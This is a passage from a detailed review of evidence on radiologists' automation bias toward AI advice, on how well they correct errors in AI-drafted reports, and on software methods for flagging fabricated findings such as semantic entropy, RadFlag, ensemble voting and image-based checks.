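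*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which participants interpreted radiographs, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss 9.6. With these numbers, one can work out how often the AI would have to be wrong before it made people less accurate overall:

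break-even error rate = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

The result is 74% for all participants and 58% for students. An AI system can therefore raise average accuracy while misleading people about individual patients. The calculation also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

The residents in Kim and colleagues' study showed the same trade-off. The software raised the share of aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall could be due to chance. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to a level similar to breast specialists'.

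EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a study of 1,200 patients in which five radiologists tried four commercial tools. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy, and some radiologists reported more false effusions and nodules with certain tools. Even so, four of the five radiologists were more confident in their readings with AI.

### Do heatmaps make wrong advice more persuasive?

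A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI model's output. In theory, it helps a radiologist notice when the model relied on the wrong area, but it could also make a wrong answer look well founded.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI suggestions, and finally with suggestions and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggested categories by one step, enough to make them wrong but plausible. The radiologists saw half of the shifted suggestions before making their own assessment and the other half afterwards, when they could still revise it.

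Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 36.1% of the cases where they saw it before making their own assessment. When they saw it afterwards, they changed their assessment to match it in 33.9% of cases. Heatmaps reduced these rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. In this experiment, heatmaps therefore seem to have made wrong advice less persuasive.

Heatmaps may not work as well against real errors. The heatmap round always came last, so the radiologists may have improved through practice. The researchers had also altered the suggestions by hand, while the heatmaps presumably still reflected the model's original assessment. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap may highlight the shadow that caused the mistake. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated system could also display heatmaps, and its users still followed many wrong suggestions.

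In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a model's real output. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images with AI suggestions that were right 70% of the time. Depending on the round, the suggestions came alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

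Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when a good heatmap accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor one accompanied a right suggestion. This may explain why Pesapane, despite his own results, warns residents that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. A heatmap's usefulness depends on it looking wrong when the advice is wrong.

### Experience, reading order, confidence and error rates

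Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in most of these experiments, but by varying amounts. In Pesapane's study, the two most experienced radiologists followed 30.0% of the wrong suggestions they saw first, compared with 41.7% for the two least experienced, but these groups are too small for a reliable comparison. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. In that study, 20 radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Wrong estimates cut the share of correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among early-stage residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among advanced ones.

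The size of the errors may explain part of this contrast. The wrong estimates in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, which an advanced resident could easily notice, while Pesapane's team shifted the category by only one step. Experience probably helps most when the advice is clearly wrong.

Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict how much radiologists benefited from AI, but they measured AI's overall effect, so their finding does not contradict this. Inexperienced readers may gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice, as the residents in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have done.

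Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

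Many experts, including Pesapane, advise radiologists to read the image before they look at the AI output. His experiment gives this advice little support, since the rates of following wrong suggestions were 36.1% when the suggestion came first and 33.9% when it came second. However, the two figures measure slightly different things, because a radiologist who sees the suggestion first might have chosen the same wrong category without it, while one who abandons a correct assessment has clearly changed their answer. Reading first also leaves a record of the radiologist's independent opinion, if the software saves it.

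Dratsch suggested showing how confident the AI is in each output, so that radiologists know when to be suspicious. A 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, gives this idea some support. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from language models, and were more likely to use the suggestions appropriately when the model's confidence was high. But showing confidence helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong, and one of the models Wang and Li tested reported complete confidence in answers that were mostly flawed.

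People sometimes follow AI advice even when they doubt it. In a study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents rated their confidence in the AI's estimates on a scale of 1 to 5. Early-stage residents gave the wrong estimates a median rating of 3 and the right ones a 4, yet many still made the wrong decision when the estimate was wrong. Advanced residents rated the wrong estimates 1.

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than most commercial tools. The error rate was 20% in Matsumoto and colleagues' study, 30% in Dratsch's and Pesapane's, and almost half in Taib's. Frequent errors might make radiologists more suspicious than they would be in a hospital, so the experiments may underestimate how likely they are to follow any given wrong suggestion. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser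 warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to good software may not notice when an update makes it worse. The prevalence effect also suggests that radiologists would miss a larger share of AI errors when those errors are rare, though fewer errors could still mean less harm overall.

### From marks and scores to paragraphs

Sánchez considers it plausible that the fluent medical prose of AI-drafted reports increases automation bias, but found no direct test of this in the studies reviewed. Kayser and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a test, because their model had learned to write its explanations from real radiology reports.

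When the AI suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. The effect was strongest when the explanation contained a lot of correct information. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than with no explanation. This is worrying for draft reports, where one false finding may appear among several accurate sentences. Participants also liked the written explanations best and thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all the models were equally accurate.

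Text made the participants more likely to agree with the AI (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). This helped when the suggestion was right, and text did not make the participants worse overall. The results may differ for specialist radiologists, who can more easily check the text against the image.

Song and colleagues gave readers longer written arguments, and their cases included CT, MRI and PET scans as well as X-rays. The odds of a reader accepting a wrong diagnosis were 1.71 times as high when the model's argument was of higher quality. In one case, a model misdiagnosed a chest-wall tumour as a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and described the scan in detail. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. However, the researchers did not vary the quality of the argument independently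 of the diagnosis. A model's arguments may be best when its wrong diagnosis is plausible, and readers might have accepted such a diagnosis without the argument.

Doctors have worked for much longer with machine-written interpretations of electrocardiograms, which are printed next to the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of tracings that the machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. These errors happened in ordinary care, so they are more realistic than the laboratory results, but a two-word label is much simpler than a radiology report.

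Drafts differ from marks and scores in other ways that could make automation bias stronger. When marking software misses a nodule, it leaves the image unmarked, whereas a draft that misses one may include the sentence "the lungs are clear". Reviewers can ignore a score they disagree with, but they have to rewrite a wrong sentence in a draft. However, they may dismiss false findings in drafts as readily as Taib's experienced readers dismissed false marks.

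None of these experiments planted an invented comparison or phone call, so they provide little evidence about unsourced statements. Most of the evidence comes from mammograms and chest radiographs. The MRI evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' small study, and the CT evidence from the mixture of cases in Song's. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no experiment that gave operators deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scanned. Wrong advice might be easier to reject during scanning, because the operator can move the probe to check a doubtful finding, while someone reading the stored images later cannot.

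## Do radiologists correct the errors in AI-drafted reports?

Radiologists who start from AI drafts sign reports that other radiologists rate about as highly as reports written without AI, and sometimes higher. These ratings don't measure how many of the drafts' errors were corrected. The main studies compared signed reports with each other, and none published a catch rate, the share of draft errors that the reviewer removes before signing.

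Signed reports can contain few errors even when radiologists catch only a small share of the errors in the drafts. Suppose hospital A's model makes 100 errors in 1,000 drafts, and its radiologists remove 80 of them. Hospital B's model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, and its radiologists remove five. Hospital B's signed reports contain fewer errors (15 against 20), although its radiologists catch 25% of errors and hospital A's catch 80%. If a software update made hospital B's model as error-prone as hospital A's, and hospital B's radiologists still caught 25% of errors, 75 would remain in the signed reports.

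### Planted errors in chest CT drafts

The most direct test so far is a small pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), in which one board-certified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started about half of the reports from a draft and the rest from a standard template for a normal scan. Different readers had drafts for different scans, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same cases.

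GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting findings from the original radiologists' reports into the normal template, without analyzing the scans. For half of the scans, the researchers also had it introduce one to three errors, including false findings and omissions. An experienced radiologist who was not one of the readers then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

The 30 reports that began as drafts contained eight significant errors (0.27 per report), while the 29 that began as templates contained 11 (0.38 per report). With so few errors, the result is compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more, even before accounting for the fact that the same three people wrote all the reports. The pilot therefore can't show whether drafts are safe or dangerous.

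The study can't show the catch rate either, because Acosta and colleagues counted the errors in the signed reports without tracing them back to the drafts. If they spread the faulty drafts evenly among the readers, about 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, with 15 to 45 errors in total. The readers could have missed more than half of the planted errors if all eight remaining errors were planted, or caught every significant one if all eight were their own mistakes.

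The editing software may have made false findings unusually easy to catch. It highlighted every abnormal statement in a draft, true or false, so an invented nodule stood out. It did not highlight omissions, because in those cases the draft kept the template's normal wording, such as "no pleural effusion". Radiologists might catch a smaller share of false findings in a hospital system without highlighting.

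The comparison group also had prewritten text to correct. Their normal template was wrong about every abnormality a patient had, so a radiologist who forgot to change a line would sign a report that omitted an abnormality. The pilot's results might have been different if this group had dictated reports from scratch. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

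### Drafts and the wording of chest X-ray reports

Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham led a larger experiment with real drafts. Five radiologists read 758 chest radiographs without AI and then with drafts from AIRead, the commercial model that Lim and colleagues later tested in Seoul. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, two thoracic radiologists scored the signed reports on a five-point scale. The median scores were 4.5 for quality and 5 for agreement, both with and without drafts. The lower scores improved slightly with drafts, but most reports were already near the top of the scale, so the scores couldn't show much improvement or much harm.

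On a subset of 258 radiographs, the readers found more of the real abnormalities when they had drafts. Their sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for lesions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Some of this gain could come from practice, because the readers always used the drafts in the second session. Sensitivity also doesn't measure false findings, so a reader who accepted every abnormality in the drafts, including invented ones, could still have had an excellent score.

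One published case shows how strongly a draft can influence what radiologists write. The draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. Without the draft, three of the five radiologists had reported a nodule, a finding that can lead to follow-up scans for cancer. With it, only one still mentioned a nodule, and the other four adopted the draft's wording. That wording would have spared the patient unnecessary scans if the spots were scars, but if one was a tumour, four radiologists would have repeated the draft's error.

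Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* says that one reader who remained sceptical of the drafts took longer with them than without them, while the other readers tended to accept them.

Hong and colleagues later reported how the behaviour of five radiologists changed over a study of 756 chest radiographs. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the share of drafts that the radiologists approved without changes rose considerably. The researchers suggest that the radiologists were growing more confident in the AI. Unless the later drafts were better or the later films easier, the radiologists must have been leaving in things they would have changed at the start. These could have been harmless matters of style or errors. The approval rate doesn't show which, and automation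 bias would also make it rise.

In an earlier study, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), clinicians revised drafts from Flamingo-CXR, a Google model. Two radiologists then judged whether they preferred each revised draft or a report that a radiologist had written alone. At least one of the two considered the revised draft as good or better in 80% of cases from Indian hospitals and 66% of cases from an American intensive care unit.

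"At least one of two" is a generous standard. If the raters judged independently, the 66% result would mean that each preferred the report written without AI about 58% of the time. Huang and colleagues note that raters in the journal version of the study, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, preferred radiologists' reports to revised drafts for the American cases but not the Indian ones. They attribute such disagreements partly to differences in clinical practice and partly to errors by the model.

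Tanno and colleagues also asked radiologists to correct errors in unedited reports. Errors in the AI's reports most often concerned a finding or its location, while errors in the radiologists' reports most often concerned a finding or its severity. The researchers therefore hoped that AI and radiologists would make up for each other's weaknesses. But they compared revised drafts by asking raters which report they preferred, and a rater can prefer a well-written report without noticing that it contains an invented comparison.

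### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues studied 11,980 radiographs for which radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital network, used AI drafts in ordinary care. They compared these reports with an equal number that the same radiologists had written shortly before they started using the model. After signing, radiologists added corrections to 17 of the reports that began as drafts (0.14%) and 16 of the earlier ones (0.13%). These counts include only errors that someone noticed, so they would exclude a fabricated finding that nobody questioned.

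Peer review can find errors that nobody noticed at the time. Radiologists rated the clinical accuracy of 800 reports, half from each period, on a four-point scale without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two periods. The radiologists also marked "extraneous content", the category closest to fabricated findings, about equally often in both.

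A sample of this size offers some reassurance about common errors but is too small to do so for rare ones. If fabricated findings remained in 1% of signed reports, the 400 reports that began as drafts would include about four. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 2%, a study would need about 2,300 reports in each group. The reviewers also gave unanimous accuracy ratings to only 61.4% of the reports.

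The radiologists clearly read the drafts before signing them. For every 100 words of the draft, they made about 31 changes in the median chest report and 63 in the median report on radiographs of other parts of the body. Many of these changes may have been stylistic, though, and a heavily edited draft can still contain a false statement.

The hospitals introduced the model gradually rather than assigning drafts at random, and radiologists had to select a template to use it. They may have avoided it for difficult films, which would make the reports that began as drafts look better. Changes in patients or staff between the two periods could also have affected the results.

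A signed report is a poor reference standard for measuring how often radiologists catch errors in drafts, as one part of the study shows. The researchers tested software that searched the drafts for urgent pneumothoraces, and it flagged 78 radiographs. They counted 56 of the alerts as correct because the radiologist's final report also described a pneumothorax. If a radiologist had signed a draft without noticing that its pneumothorax was fabricated, this method would have counted the alert as correct.

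Northwestern could still estimate a catch rate from its records, because the system saves both the drafts and the final reports. Independent radiologists would have to look for errors in a sample of the drafts, without seeing the final reports, and then check which of those errors remained in the final reports.

### Aidoc's First Read results

The largest set of results comes from Aidoc's test of its own product, First Read, a still-investigational system that drafts reports for CT scans and chest X-rays. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) gives preliminary results from more than 20,000 cases, which Aidoc released on 30 November 2026. Specialist radiologists graded signed reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which ones had begun with First Read.

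| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

With more than 20,000 cases, the CT difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Selection could be a more serious problem, and blinding the reviewers does not prevent it. The value of the comparison depends on who chose the cases and whether the researchers randomly assigned cases to be read with First Read. If radiologists could choose when to use it, they may have used it for simpler scans. If only some practices adopted it, the difference might reflect the quality of the practices.

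If the comparison is fair, First Read would benefit patients overall, and on both CT and radiographs. But the reviewers graded signed reports, not drafts, so even a fair comparison wouldn't show what share of draft errors the radiologists caught. A fall in discrepancies could mean that the drafts contained few errors, that the radiologists corrected many, or that the drafts helped them find enough disease they would otherwise have missed to outweigh the errors they didn't correct.

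### Time saved on typing or on looking

Most studies of drafts also measured time. The table adds two results from the systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni, one on brain MRI and one on drafts of only the impression.

| Study | Task | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | Report a chest CT (median) | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | −24% |
| Hong's first reader study | Read a chest X-ray (mean) | 34.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds | −42% |
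| Huang and colleagues | Report a radiograph in daily care (mean) | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | −16% |
| Brain MRI study | Read a scan | 61 seconds | 53 seconds | −13% |
| Impression study | Edit an impression | 12.2 seconds | 18.3 seconds | +50% |

Radiologists can save time by typing and dictating less, which is harmless, or by looking at the image less, which could lead them to catch fewer errors. None of these measurements distinguishes between the two. Time savings also varied widely between readers. In Acosta and colleagues' pilot, one reader's mean time fell from 717 to 398 seconds with drafts, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. The three readers rated how likely they were to recommend the system to colleagues at 5, 9 and 10 out of 10.

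Correcting a draft takes work. In the impression study, readers changed an average of 12.3 words in the AI's impressions, compared with 5.7 in the radiologist baseline. A reviewer who checks thoroughly may save little time, as Hong's sceptical reader found. A hospital that expects every radiologist to be 40% faster with drafts may therefore discourage the checking it relies on for safety.

Huang, Zhu and Ni classified only 15 of the 101 studies in their review as supervised drafting, in which clinicians work with the AI's text as they write. They classified only five as prospective or real-world, and rated the certainty of the evidence on safety as very low. The results above provide little evidence on whether radiologists catch errors in MRI drafts, and none on ultrasound.

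### How average quality can rise while fabrications get through

Drafts can remove one kind of error while adding another. Aidoc's CT results amount to 44 important discrepancies per 1,000 reports without First Read and 24 with it. In a hypothetical split, the 44 would consist of 40 missed or misjudged abnormalities and 4 false findings, and the 24 would consist of 14 missed or misjudged abnormalities and 10 false findings. False findings would then have more than doubled even though the total fell by 45%. The published totals can't rule out such an increase, so researchers have to count false findings separately.

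Rare errors also have little effect on average scores. If 1% of reports contained a serious fabricated finding and each of them lost two points on a four-point scale, the average would drop by only 0.02 points. Slightly clearer wording in the other 99% could raise the average overall, even if every fabricated finding remained.

Some studies count only clinically significant errors, which would exclude most of the hallucinations that radiologists logged in Corbière and colleagues' altered CT reports. The radiologists considered 35% of all errors significant in chest reports and 24% in abdominal ones. Ignoring harmless errors makes sense for studying harm to patients, but less so for studying whether reviewers check what they sign, because someone who leaves in an invented cyst may also leave in an invented tumour.

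Peer reviewers may also miss unsourced statements, which can't be disproved from the image alone. If neither the original radiologist nor the peer reviewer opens the archive, both will miss a false "unchanged since March", and the study will record that they agreed.

### Planted errors in clinical notes and finished reports

Better measurements of human review exist for AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Their drafts contain fabrications much like those in radiology. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) reports an audit of three commercial scribes, two of which described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination was possible.

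Fox and colleagues also summarise a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors but had no transcript or recording to check them against. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and roughly the same share of objective errors. In other studies that Fox and colleagues cite, people caught as many as 92%, depending on the task and whether they had the source.

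The most important difference for radiology is probably whether the reviewer has the source. A radiologist checking a false pneumothorax has the image on screen, so the catch rate could be well above a third. But a radiologist checking an invented phone call or a statement about an earlier scan is much like Biro's physicians, unless the phone log or archive is also open. For these statements, a catch rate of a quarter to a third may be a reasonable first guess, though no radiology study has tested it.

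Human review looks far more effective in a result reported by *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of these errors are probably easier to notice than fabricated findings, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a fabricated finding usually reads like any other. The same review suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot, but the physicians in Biro's study caught them about as often as other errors, perhaps because without a transcript they had little to check either kind against.

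Radiologists do better when their only task is to find mistakes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports and planted errors such as omissions, insertions, misspellings and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. This was proofreading, and some errors, such as misspellings, were visible in the text alone. A radiologist who is also reading the scan, with a long list of patients waiting, will probably catch fewer errors.

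Reviewers can miss errors even when they have a correct version to compare with. In Corbière and colleagues' study, radiologists had the original reports but logged an average of 4.2 errors each in versions with five to seven planted ones. That is about 70% if those versions contained six errors on average. In versions with one or two planted errors, they logged an average of 1.3, or almost 90% if the versions averaged 1.5. These percentages are rough, because a radiologist might have logged two planted errors as one or considered a change acceptable. The radiologists raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of versions with no planted errors.

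In all these experiments, people actually reviewed the text. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that human review protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and the review takes place. It finds that the published evidence on scribes establishes neither. The edits at Northwestern show that radiologists worked on the drafts, but not that they compared each sentence with the image.

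### What a decisive trial would record

A decisive trial would follow individual errors from the draft to the signed report. For each case, the researchers would need:

- the draft exactly as the radiologist received it, and a list of the images and records the model was given;
- a list of the draft's errors, drawn up by people who had not seen the signed report and who could consult a same-day CT, earlier scans and phone records;
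- the signed report, with a note of whether the radiologist deleted, corrected or kept each error;
- any true statements that the radiologist wrongly removed, since someone who deleted everything doubtful would have a perfect catch rate for false findings;
- the time spent, and whether the radiologist opened the earlier scans.

The results should give separate catch rates for false findings, unsourced statements and omissions, because a single average could hide a rate near zero for invented phone calls. The trial should also randomly assign some cases to radiologists working without drafts. Radiologists report false findings on their own too, so only a comparison group can show how many the drafts add to signed reports.

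Waiting for errors to occur naturally would make the trial very large. To estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 250 errors. If 11% of drafts contain a false finding, as in the study with 8,580 assessments, they would need about 2,300 drafts. For a fabrication that appears in one draft in 500, they would need about 125,000. Planting errors would reduce the number of drafts needed, but researchers can't put false findings into the reports of patients who are awaiting treatment.

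Researchers could instead slip old scans with altered drafts into radiologists' normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, provided that the signed reports never reached a patient's record. The planted errors should resemble those that real models make and be about as rare, so that reviewers are no more suspicious than usual. The trial would also need many more than three or five radiologists, because with so few, the average catch rate depends heavily on who takes part. Hong's sceptical reader, for example, probably had a different catch rate from the four who accepted the drafts more readily.

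## Can software flag a fabricated finding before the report is signed?

Software can flag some fabricated findings, but the methods tested so far either miss most of them or also remove many true findings. Each method compares the draft with other answers from the same model, the output of other models, the image, or the rest of the report, and will miss a fabrication that agrees with whatever it uses for comparison.

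### Asking the same model several times

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, used it to decide which answers to withhold:

1. They asked a model the same question about the same image 15 times, with a setting that makes its choice of words more random.
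2. The model compared the answers in pairs and grouped those with the same meaning.
3. The software calculated the entropy of the groups and withheld the answer if the result was above a threshold.

The formula, in which *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, is:

entropy = − Σ *pᵢ* log₁₀ *pᵢ*

Suppose a model describes the same chest film ten times. It reports a left pneumothorax six times, a normal film three times and an effusion once. The entropy is −(0.6 log₁₀ 0.6 + 0.3 log₁₀ 0.3 + 0.1 log₁₀ 0.1), or about 0.39. This is above 0.3, the stricter of the study's two thresholds, so the software would withhold the answer. If nine of the ten answers reported the pneumothorax, the entropy would be 0.14 and the answer would pass, even if the patient had no pneumothorax.

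Wienholt and colleagues tested the method on 706 questions. With the stricter threshold, GPT-4o answered only 334 of them, but its accuracy on those was 76.3%, up from 51.7% on the full set. The method withheld about 262 of the model's 341 wrong answers and about 110 of its 365 correct ones.

Of the 334 questions that GPT-4o still answered, 294 asked about the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ, not about disease. Without the filter, GPT-4o correctly answered 13.6% of the test's 125 questions about abnormalities. The filter let through 11 of its answers to these questions, four of them correct. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same questions fell from 12.8% to 9.7% with the filter. In a separate set of cases that asked for a diagnosis, the filter kept five of GPT-4o's 60 answers about CT images, one of them correct, and 10 of its 60 about MRI, three of them correct. Newer models may do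 better, but these results give little reason to expect that the filter would catch a false finding in a report.

Entropy measures how much a model's answers agree with each other without checking them against the image, so it does not flag a fabrication that the model repeats consistently. Merlin, the CT model that often wrongly described the uterus as removed, would probably repeat that claim in most of its samples. A skin fold that resembles a pneumothorax could also mislead a model in the same way every time.

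A draft report contains many statements, and a score for a whole response does little to show which phrases the image supports (*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) checked drafts sentence by sentence. They generated one draft with little randomness and several more with greater randomness, and GPT-4 counted how many of the extra drafts supported each sentence in the first. The software flagged sentences with too little support.

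In 208 chest X-ray drafts from MedVersa, RadFlag flagged 28% of the hallucinated sentences, and 73% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinated. It worked best on medical devices and bones. For the lungs, the pleura and the heart, it flagged about as many true sentences as false ones. It counted a sentence as supported if another draft reported the same finding, even with a different size or location, so it would miss many invented measurements.

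RadFlag can also pick out whole drafts for extra review. The 57 drafts it flagged averaged 4.2 hallucinations each, compared with 1.9 in the 151 it accepted. But because there were so many more accepted drafts, they contained over half of all the hallucinations.

A later comparison was less favourable. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applied RadFlag and semantic entropy to MIMIC-CXR reports from four models. Both methods had an area under the ROC curve between 0.53 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Access to the drafting model's internal activity might help. *ReXTrust* (2024) describes a detector that uses this activity to assess each claim in a MedVersa draft, but a hospital could use this approach only if the vendor provided access.

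### Comparing several models

Wang and Li combined the outputs of the six models in their chest X-ray study by a vote on each of 12 conditions. The table shows how the voting rule affected both kinds of error.

| Rule for reporting a condition | Absent conditions reported | Real conditions missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two models | 14.9% | 30.0% |
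| At least three models | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four models | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Models with more accurate confidence ratings count for more | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Models with a better record on that condition count for more | 5.0% | 51.9% |

Wang and Li's main result is that the ensemble reduced fabrication by up to 84.8%, from 32.9% to 5.0%. This overstates the improvement a hospital could expect, because the 32.9% baseline counts a condition as reported if any of the six models mentions it. Of the rules that didn't discard nearly everything, the one that best avoided fabrications also missed more than half of the real conditions. This could be a bad trade, because reviewers probably catch false findings more easily than omissions.

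Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each report a false effusion on 20% of healthy patients' films. If their errors are independent, both do so on 4% of the films, so keeping only the effusions that both report removes 80% of each model's false ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both do so on 12% of the films, and the same rule removes only 40%. With a correlation of 0.82, it removes about 14%.

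Errors by the models Wang and Li tested had pairwise correlations from 0.11 to 0.82, averaging 0.46. These correlations measure whether two models' answers both contained some error, which need not be the same invented finding. The highest was between Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which both tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. Drafting models trained on the same public reports may also share habits, so a second model's agreement could be weak evidence that a finding is real.

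Wang and Li also suggest an alarm that needs much less computation: flag any answer longer than 745 characters. In their data, it flagged 68.7% of the answers with a hallucination and 10.7% of those without. Much of this success came from mixing request types, because yes-or-no answers were short and less often wrong. Length was a weaker signal among descriptions of all the findings, which most resemble draft reports, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.645 compared with 0.782 overall.

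The five models that wrote text averaged between 1,229 and 2,084 characters on those descriptions, so the alarm would go off for most of them. It would rarely go off for AIRead's much shorter drafts, even though they often contained false findings.

### Checking the draft against the image

Grounding ties each statement in a draft to the image region that supports it, for example by drawing a box around that region for the reviewer to check. But if the same model wrote the sentence and drew the box, the box is not independent evidence, because the model can draw one around a skin fold or normal lung. A sentence about an invented phone call has no image region to box, so software could treat a missing box as a reason to question the sentence.

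Zhou and colleagues tested whether each abnormality reported in a draft was based on the relevant area of the image. A separate model locates that area, the software blacks it out, and the drafting model describes the altered image. If the drafting model still reports the abnormality, the claim probably came from learned text patterns rather than from that area.

This test can't show whether a claim is true. If a model mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, covering the fold may make the claim disappear, which suggests the model used the image but not that it read it correctly. Zhou and colleagues therefore combined the test with a check of factual accuracy. On MIMIC-CXR reports, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.57 and 0.64, slightly better than RadFlag and semantic entropy but still a poor basis for deciding which sentences to delete.

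A more direct approach is to have separate software read the image. For *CheXPoT*, Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise 14 labels (12 types of abnormality, medical devices and "no finding"). Their system splits a draft into claims, checks each one against the classifier's results, and has a language model rewrite the draft without the unsupported claims. Each report took about nine seconds and cost less than one US cent.

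In MedGemma's drafts for 4,145 chest X-rays, precision (the share of reported labels that were correct) rose from 19.2% to 46.8%. Much of this gain came from the "no finding" label, which made up more than half of the correct labels in the test. For abnormalities alone, precision rose from roughly 13% to 25%, judging by the published figures. The system removed about 70% of the false abnormalities, but also about a third of the true ones.

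Correcting the drafts removed most false reports of pneumothorax, but also many true ones. MedGemma's original drafts correctly reported a pneumothorax in 32 of the 101 patients whose reports described one, but also made about 340 false reports. After correction, false reports fell to about 28, but the drafts mentioned only 15 of the 101 real cases. Because the system rewrites the draft, a reviewer wouldn't know that it had deleted a true pneumothorax. Showing the doubtful sentence with a warning would at least leave the decision to the reviewer.

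Guo and colleagues also tested MAIRA-2, which Microsoft designed to write grounded reports. A separate check helped it too, raising its precision from 15.6% to 42.1%. However, the correct labels came from radiologists' reports, and the classifier was trained on reports from the same collection. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning what those radiologists tended to mention, and the system might do less well at another hospital.

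Measurements need a different kind of check. Wang and Li mention FactCheXcker, a tool that corrects fabricated measurements in chest X-ray reports after a model has drafted them. To check the 18 mm nodule in the invented draft, such software would have to find the nodule, measure it in pixels and convert that to millimetres. It would fail if it measured the wrong shadow or couldn't find the nodule's edge.

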